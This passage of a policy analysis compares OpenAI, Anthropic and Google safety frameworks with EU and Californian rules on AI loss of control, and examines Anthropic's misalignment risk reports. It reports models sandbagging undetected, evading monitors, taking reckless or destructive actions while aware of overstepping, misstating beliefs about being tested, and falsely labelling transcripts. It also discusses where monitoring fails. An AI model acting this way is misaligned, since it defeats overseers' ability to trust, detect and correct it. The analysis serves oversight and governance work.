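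OpenAI changed its framework more in 2025, especially on misalignment, than *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) suggests. The article dates most of the existing framework to December 2023. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and combined monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

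No successor appears among OpenAI's safety posts up to 9 November 2026, so version 2 still seems to be in force. OpenAI has instead published other documents on parts of the problem:

- In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how it would investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. This is a voluntary scheme for reporting what has already happened, and does not fill the gap left by the missing threshold.
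- Later that month, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be necessary before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on a framework to codify this.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised its safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Misalignment appears alongside misuse in the section on external deployment.

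OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, but says in it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A proposal from 30 November gives the best hint of where misalignment might go next. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the industry's first common threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would compare models' capabilities using several measures, including perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

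This would nearly revive Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, Google's abandoned threshold for models that monitoring could not keep in check. Perplexity would not measure whether a model was deceiving anyone, so developers would still need separate evidence that their monitors worked. But the ability to escape oversight would have a threshold, whereas OpenAI now lists it only as a subject for research.

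### Is a research category enough?

The best argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that a threshold needs a way to measure whether a model has reached it. Google's stealth threshold and Anthropic's AI R&D-4 both proved hard to define without one. If OpenAI had written a similar threshold in 2025, it might have argued about the definition and learned little about the risk. With a Research Category, the company can develop threat models and tests first, and its Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the framework when the evidence is good enough.

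It also makes some sense to have each of the other categories cover the risk that a model undermines its safeguards, because a model's ability to deceive its overseers matters most when it could do serious harm once they stop watching. OpenAI could require every case for releasing a dangerous model to show that its safeguards would still work if the model tried to deceive its overseers. That would be more precise than a general threshold for deceptive models, many of which might be too weak to do much harm.

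But OpenAI has not made that a requirement. The relevant column of its table is headed "potential response", so OpenAI can leave the response unused without breaking its own rules. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports show that a company can take on a firmer duty without a precise measure, and OpenAI could make a similar commitment now.

The measurability criterion also works badly for this risk. As models get better at hiding what they can do, tests of that ability become less reliable, so the risk looks less suitable for tracking just as it becomes more serious. For example, OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors, which is a good reason to set a threshold, but also warned that a misaligned model could corrupt the tests OpenAI would use to enforce one.

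In practice, the gap is smaller for OpenAI's leading models than it was in 2025. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity before Astra reached Critical, so the cyber category already covers the models most able to cause severe harm. The gap remains for models that are weak at hacking but are used in trusted roles. A small model that checks Astra's logs might never reach a cyber threshold, but if it ignored what it was supposed to report, one of the main safeguards on Astra would fail.

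## What do European and Californian rules make companies say about loss of control?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for a model that escapes human control, but its Frontier Governance Framework does. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Publishes Governance Framework as AI Regulation Bites* dates the second framework to 28 May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to comply with a European code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

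### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

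The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not treat misalignment as a separate risk. The law firm BCLP notes that an appendix lists misalignment with human intent as a model propensity and the ability to evade human oversight as a capability. The code counts both as sources of risk, so a company has to consider them as possible causes of harm.

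Under the code, companies must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company therefore cannot leave out loss of control on the grounds that it is hard to measure. By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a risk to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask each signatory to write a framework that includes:

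- tiers of risk, with a justification for them and for the point at which the company considers a risk acceptable;
- a general description of the safeguards each tier would require;
- an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It could be very informative about loss of control, because a company with a tier for models that evade monitoring would have to estimate when it will build such a model and state its assumptions.

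The public may not see these estimates. Within five business days of confirming a framework, companies must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the framework it wrote for the code.

The code partly covers internal use. Signatories must consider the models they are developing and using as well as those they sell, and run lighter tests throughout a model's life. But they must complete the full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and again after certain later changes, so a company could use a new model internally for months first. Google's framework has much the same gap.

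### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is built around the term "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

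- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last two cover much of what people mean by loss of control, but neither requires misalignment. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to extort money from thousands of companies and leaves it running. The agent is doing what its user wants, but its conduct could still fall under the second item.

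California's law uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, and its definition of catastrophic risk differs from the European one. If a model copied itself to rented servers and nobody could delete the copies, that would count as loss of control under the European rules. It would be a catastrophic risk under California's law only if the copies could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale the law specifies.

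The law comes closest to addressing misalignment in its list of "critical safety incidents", which includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, but nobody has to be hurt. The developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, so reporting depends on the developer's monitoring to detect the deception.

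| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What the public sees | At OpenAI, a summary of the framework | The framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments |
| What the authorities see | The unredacted framework and reports on how the company has carried it out | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and reports of critical safety incidents |
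| Internal use | Lighter tests throughout; a full assessment at least before release | The framework must explain how the company manages the risk |

The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations during training once excluded most models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major laboratories would probably train models above it soon.

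SB 53 is more explicit than the code about models used inside the company. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out what a company has told the state about its unreleased models.

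### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR (2025) used the same four in an example framework based on the code and SB 53.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines elements of both sets of rules. It starts with the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as in the code. It also includes evading a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, as in SB 53. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the baseline requirements of these laws.

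The tiers describe both how good a model is at ordinary work and how well it can deceive:

| Tier | Ordinary work | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but is not close to expert level | Shows basic situational awareness when prompted; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection by a variety of evaluation methods, and can evade chain-of-thought monitoring |
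| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

In OpenAI's examples, a Tier 1 model may subtly underperform on a test when someone instructs it to. A Tier 2 model can hide software flaws that expert reviewers don't find. A Tier 3 model can carry out detailed plans without being detected and acquire resources while people try to stop it.

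The deception part of OpenAI's Tier 3 is very close to Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which Google removed a month earlier. Both cover models whose developers cannot rule out a loss of control by monitoring them. OpenAI's public marker is less useful than Google's was, because Tier 3 also describes a model that outperforms the best human experts, and a model might be impossible to monitor long before it is that capable.

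It is unclear how OpenAI would classify a model that has only one of the two abilities in a tier's loss-of-control description. OpenAI joins alternative conditions with "OR" in its top cyber and biological tiers, but for loss of control it lists the two abilities one after the other. For example, a model that writes code like a junior engineer but evades every monitor would be in Tier 1 for its work and at least Tier 2 for its deception. If a tier requires both abilities, OpenAI would give this model the lowest rating.

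OpenAI says that "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", the tiers remain exploratory and may change substantially. OpenAI presumably makes this exception because self-improvement is already a Tracked Category in its Preparedness Framework. But none of the three descriptions mentions self-improvement, so readers must consult the Preparedness Framework for a definite threshold.

OpenAI's "exploratory" treatment of loss of control still goes further than Google's did in version 3.0 of its framework, where Google declined to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment levels. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If the remaining risk in any category is above an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. But it does not say what level is acceptable, which safeguards each tier requires, or when it expects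 to reach the next tier. The code calls for all three, and they may appear in the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office.

### Which tier fits GPT-6 Astra?

The framework predates GPT-6 Astra's release and does not assign any model to a tier. OpenAI says it records its assessment results in model reports and publishes details in system cards, so an official rating for Astra would belong in those documents.

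Astra sandbagged without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors, which fits much of the Tier 2 description. Testers had to push the model to do these things, but they still count because Tier 2 concerns what a model can do. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that exploits gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so".

The main doubt is whether Astra can get past monitors reliably, since doing so only sometimes may not be enough for Tier 2. However, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. It has also said it would probably fail to catch Astra sandbagging covertly, which makes Tier 2 hard to rule out.

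The case for Tier 3 is weaker because hiding an ability in a test is not the same as evading human control. To qualify, Astra would also have to outperform the best experts on most complex projects.

The rating for cyber offence is easier to work out because its Tier 3 is defined in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra meets that threshold.

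### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. According to Anthropic, the framework sets out tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control".

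Anthropic (2025) had distinguished these last two terms in its pilot risk report two months earlier. It used "sabotage" for autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It expected loss of control to result from sabotage but to cover a somewhat narrower set of outcomes. Misalignment was the broadest term and included lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code that cheats a test. If Anthropic uses the words the same way in the compliance framework, the category covers the most dangerous results of misalignment but not everyday misbehaviour.

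The categories in the compliance framework differ from those in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic described both lists on its website in July 2026:

- **Responsible Scaling Policy:** chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains such as AI development.
- **Frontier Compliance Framework:** cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation.

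Anthropic has since added harmful manipulation, which was not in its December 2025 description. This risk is one of the four specified in the code, but Anthropic does not say in its summary why it made the addition.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a law of its own in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026. It would require developers to test for four catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. Like the Responsible Scaling Policy, the proposal keeps loss of control separate from automated research, but it uses the regulators' name for the risk.

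### Google's framework

Google does not seem to have published a separate document for either set of rules, although it may have given one to the AI Office in confidence. Its public categories are those of its Frontier Safety Framework, which separates misuse from machine learning research and misalignment. The framework has no category for loss of control, and the closest threshold is the Tracked Capability Level for stealth.

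Google does use the term elsewhere, as a chapter title in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind (2025) also used the verbs "direct, modify or shut down" when it announced version 3.0 of the framework, ten weeks after the publication of the code, which uses the same three verbs. Google may have taken them from the code, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, it has a single taxonomy, and its promises about stealth and automated research are legally binding in California. That would make the framework easier to follow and harder to ignore, but it would also give Google's lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest, because breaking any of them could lead to a penalty.

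### Which document decides a release, and which can a regulator enforce?

An OpenAI model has to satisfy both the Preparedness Framework and the company's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the compliance document refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. The Safety Advisory Group gives recommendations under both. But the Frontier Governance Framework has its own rule against deploying a model with unacceptable residual risk, so a model could pass the Preparedness Framework and still be barred by this rule.

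At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy is more clearly the main guide. Its Risk Reports explain whether the company will continue to develop and deploy its models. The compliance framework also describes tiers and safeguards, but Anthropic presents it as the document for meeting legal requirements and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be.

The compliance documents are easier for a regulator to enforce. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can sue to collect. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets this law, and Anthropic has designated its Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic published a Risk Report a month late, it would break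 its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it might not break the law unless the compliance framework makes the same promise.

SB 53 still applies to the voluntary documents in some ways. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore face a penalty for lying about its voluntary safeguards, even if it would face none for breaking its promise to use them. The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy is part of the company's framework, because the law defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

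The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit may matter more. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Such reports could be the main way outsiders learn of broken promises on internal use.

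SB 53 stops companies from abandoning their safety practices "quietly", as Anthropic argues, but it still lets them do so openly. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The AI Office has more room to judge whether the promises are good enough. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The office could therefore challenge a company whose rules on loss of control are weak, even if the company follows them faithfully. The office can enforce the Act's rules one year after they take effect for new models and two years after for existing ones, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The rules took effect in August 2025, so the office's powers should now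 cover models such as Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Where the two taxonomies disagree

OpenAI's two frameworks differ most clearly on what counts as severe harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model evaded control and caused $5 billion in damage, the incident would be well above the legal threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework but far below the voluntary one in the Preparedness Framework.

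OpenAI also treats evasion of oversight differently in the two documents, and goes further in the one written for compliance. In the voluntary Preparedness Framework, evasion of oversight is a Research Category, so it has no threshold. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it helps define Tiers 2 and 3, and OpenAI has to decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

It does not close every gap in the Preparedness Framework, because its scope is narrower. It covers frontier models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might get round oversight. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on the legal thresholds for computing power. A small model that checks Astra's logs could fall below those thresholds, and even if OpenAI assessed it, it would probably not be capable enough to reach Tier 2.

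Anthropic's compliance framework differs most from its Responsible Scaling Policy on cyber offence, which has tiers in the framework but no threshold in the policy. Automated research has a threshold in the policy but is missing from the framework's list of categories, though loss of control may cover it. Anthropic's duty to obtain external review and its remaining commitments to delay depend on that threshold, so the part of its system with the strongest consequences for misalignment is in the document that California would find harder to enforce.

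## What do Anthropic's published arguments about misalignment risk contain?

Anthropic's policy requires regular Risk Reports, each of which argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic developed this argument, which is close to a safety case in form, in a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Google's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on what the model could not do, while Anthropic also relies on evidence that its models behave well and on safeguards that should stop them if they don't.

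### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as well as future models within a specified scope. Anthropic could therefore apply it to a similar new model without starting again.

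Anthropic's misalignment safety case is 60 pages long and describes nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. It took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Researchers often sort such arguments by whether they claim that the model could not do the harm (capability), would not try to (alignment), or would not get away with it (control). Bowman found this approach inadequate for today's models, probably because none of the three kinds of argument is strong enough alone. Models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, nobody can prove that their values are sound, and no monitor catches everything.

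Anthropic was more reassuring about long covert plans than about one-off harmful acts. That makes sense. A model can delete a safety check without any plan, but to carry out a long plan it has to keep its goal hidden through many tasks, and each task gives testers and monitors another chance to notice.

### The reports of February and April 2026

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic began with three claims:

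- **Prior expectations.** Anthropic argued from its experience with earlier models, from what its training rewards, and from the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned.
- **The alignment assessment.** Tests before release found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and only limited misalignment that depended on context. Anthropic also saw little risk that test material had leaked into training, or that training had improved the test scores without improving the behaviour they were meant to measure.
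- **Inability to undermine the assessment.** Opus 4.6 was not reliable enough on complex tasks to fool the people testing it. Under this claim Anthropic also discussed how often the model recognised tests and how realistic the tests were.

The third claim supports the alignment assessment, because good test results are weak evidence if the model could have faked them. It resembles Google's inability argument, but it requires only that the model can't deceive its testers, even if it is capable of harm. Both arguments get weaker as models improve.

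The first Risk Report under version 3 of the policy came out the same month. Anthropic organised its section on sabotage under the same three claims, with almost identical headings, and seems to have largely reused the Opus 4.6 argument, even though the new report was supposed to cover the company's models as a whole.

In April, Anthropic applied the approach to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic issued corrections, one of which clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. An attacker needs only one weak point in the full system, and even a detector that recognises 98% of the bad actions it checks can't catch those that never reach it.

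### The August 2026 argument in full

By August, Anthropic had rebuilt the argument around eight claims. Its main conclusion in the August Risk Report is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. Most of the argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

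Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. For example, a model that put its own survival first in every task would be pervasively misaligned, while one that falsified results only when it could not meet a deadline would have context-dependent misalignment.

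**How the harm could come about.** Anthropic thinks use of its models inside the company is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than customers' use. It considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. For example, staff could restore a corrupted dataset from a backup if they noticed in time, but they could not recall a copy of the model that had already left the company's servers.

A separate claim covers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, such as safety experiments. A monitor that searches for harmful actions might miss this, because each result would look like ordinary mediocre work.

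Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The published capability figures mostly measure other abilities. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index.

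These scores bear on the claim indirectly. A model that is better at research would probably be better placed to sabotage it, and would be given more of it to do, but could still be bad at hiding the sabotage. Model 2 had also not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic lists as limitations of its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

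In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. This ranking helps readers spot a decline from one model to the next, but it is little help in judging absolute risk, because the best-aligned model so far could still be dangerous.

Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic's study of its internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that it is overstepping. Anthropic argues that this known misalignment has low expected harm. The model's awareness makes the behavior harder to dismiss as clumsiness, but overstepping to finish a user's task still falls short of pursuing a plan of its own.

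**What would stop them.** Anthropic monitors internal use with automated systems that review activity afterwards. It also isolates models in sandboxes, requires code review, protects the weights, and uses classifiers that block some actions immediately. Its confidence in these safeguards varies with the kind of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the problem | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
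|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The ratings in the last column apply to use inside the company. For use by customers, Anthropic considers prevention only "somewhat likely", even for known and context-dependent misalignment. To complete the argument, Anthropic also claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The second claim is hard to support with evidence, because nobody can test for a route to harm they haven't thought of.

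### Where the weight falls

The bottom row of the table matters most to anyone worried about a scheming model. If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop a pervasively misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, they would leave 40% of the risk in place. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the claim that Anthropic has not unknowingly built such a model.

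Anthropic supports that claim in four ways, and gives each a rating:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that Anthropic actually used is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of these is enough to support "very unlikely" alone, so Anthropic has to combine them, which is reasonable if they are fairly independent. But the record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones both depend largely on observing models in tests. If Claude models had been recognising those tests for several generations, both would be wrong for the same reason. The evidence about training is less exposed to this problem, but Anthropic rates it as weaker.

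The claims about safeguards also depend on monitors running wherever Anthropic thinks they do. The same Risk Report contains a counterexample from biological misuse. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both logging and the blocking of dangerous biological content on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges.

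Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse but concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". These filters were not the ones used to detect sabotage, but a similar mistake in those could leave a model unmonitored while Anthropic assessed the risk as if the monitor were working.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) still gave the earlier rating, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (quoted in Thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

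This saves a lot of work when Anthropic releases several models a year. But a mistake about the reference model also carries over to the assessment of every model compared with it.

| Document | Date | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| First Risk Report | February 2026 | Very low |
| Update on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
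| Opus 5 system card | 24 July 2026 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic therefore changed the rating in the three weeks after the Opus 5 card, before it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". But The Next Web reports that Anthropic also said its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the decision.

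It can be correct to change a conclusion while standing by the argument for it. Suppose the argument implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and there is a 5% chance that the argument is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, double what the argument alone implies. An embarrassing incident can raise the chance that the argument is wrong without showing which step failed.

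Readers can't see which step of the argument Anthropic now trusts less. The incidents might mean that known misalignment is more harmful than the company had thought, or that the models behave differently outside its alignment tests, and those problems call for different remedies. If the company's judgement differs from its written argument, the argument also becomes a poorer guide to what would change its mind again.

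### What METR could and could not check

Anthropic has given METR increasing access to its evidence, though not in every review. For the pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, but it still had to assume good faith on many claims. It warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. At that stage, METR was therefore better able to check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence than to check the evidence itself.

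Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the version dated 11 February and one of the version dated 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. It recommended that readers use the review of the original, which records its opinion of the report as first received. This is a sensible precaution, because if a company can fix problems before a reviewer publishes its verdict, the public learns only that the final draft was good.

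To review the February version, METR used its own measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete, and preliminary results from tests it had not released. It also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. According to METR, Anthropic shared a draft of its internal stress-testing team's review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

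METR found that the February Risk Report's section on automated research was inadequately supported. The section relied on a survey of 16 employees. Staff know how useful the model is in their own work, but they were judging a product their employer sells, and a group that small could easily miss an unusual use elsewhere in the company.

The August misalignment section, which contains Anthropic's most elaborate argument, got a fairly light review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR's three reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions. They expected future reviews to follow different terms.

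METR had much better access for its review of the automated research section. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on that information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July.

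METR raised this doubt five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold. According to Thezvi's summary, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

METR's reviews of the August report came out two to three months later. When the report appeared, The Next Web noted that Anthropic's trustees had not used their power to request an outside review.

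### Evidence from models that recognise tests

Anthropic admits in the August report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than it believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also says models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers think, which would make it less certain that the models cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

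Test recognition seems to be a growing problem. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates but did not always write that it had. Unspoken recognition is harder to deal with because testers can discard a transcript in which the model mentions being tested, but may count one as reassuring if the model recognized the test silently.

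A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model is pervasively misaligned, and let *m* be the chance that the tests would miss the problem. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model is misaligned after passing is:

P(misaligned | passed) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 5% and the tests miss only 5% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.3%. If there is also a 50% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the tests and behave well throughout, the tests would miss 52.5% of misaligned models, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 2.7%. The remaining risk is about ten times as high in the second case, even though the test results are the same.

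A model's recognition that it is being tested also affects tests of its abilities. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers two reasons why a model might underperform on purpose. A misaligned model might do so to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A model might also be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which tests of covert ability often require. A low score could therefore reflect inability, honesty or scheming. Only inability supports the claim that the model lacks covert capabilities, though honesty would be a good sign about its tendencies.

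A model's statements about whether it is being tested may not show what it believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines a case in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during an evaluation. Testers had told the model it was in a simulation, and it repeatedly wrote that it believed this. But there was clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found the model's actions consistent with knowing this.

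Anthropic then altered the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This weakens the explanation that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. It also suggests that a model saying "I believe this is a test" is poor evidence of what it has concluded, whether its behaviour is good or bad.

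Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic and to measure more precisely when models recognize that they are being tested, though it admits that its measures are imperfect. Logs of ordinary internal use avoid part of this problem because the work is real. But someone has to read the logs, and a model that waits for a rare opportunity may leave no evidence in them.

### Models that produce the evidence about models

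Claude now does much of that reading. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched for similar cases. Its first search, by an AI agent, covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

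People could not have done this alone, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take more than 150,000 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work. Without a model, nearly all of the transcripts would realistically go unread.

Still, a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it reviews, since Anthropic trains both in similar ways. If both treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, the reviewer will pass it without intending to deceive. Deliberate mislabelling is a more remote worry, but Lynch, Bowman and colleagues observed AI agents in simulations giving transcripts false labels to influence what happened later. The simulations show that a model can behave this way, but the scenarios were artificial, so they provide little evidence of how often one would.

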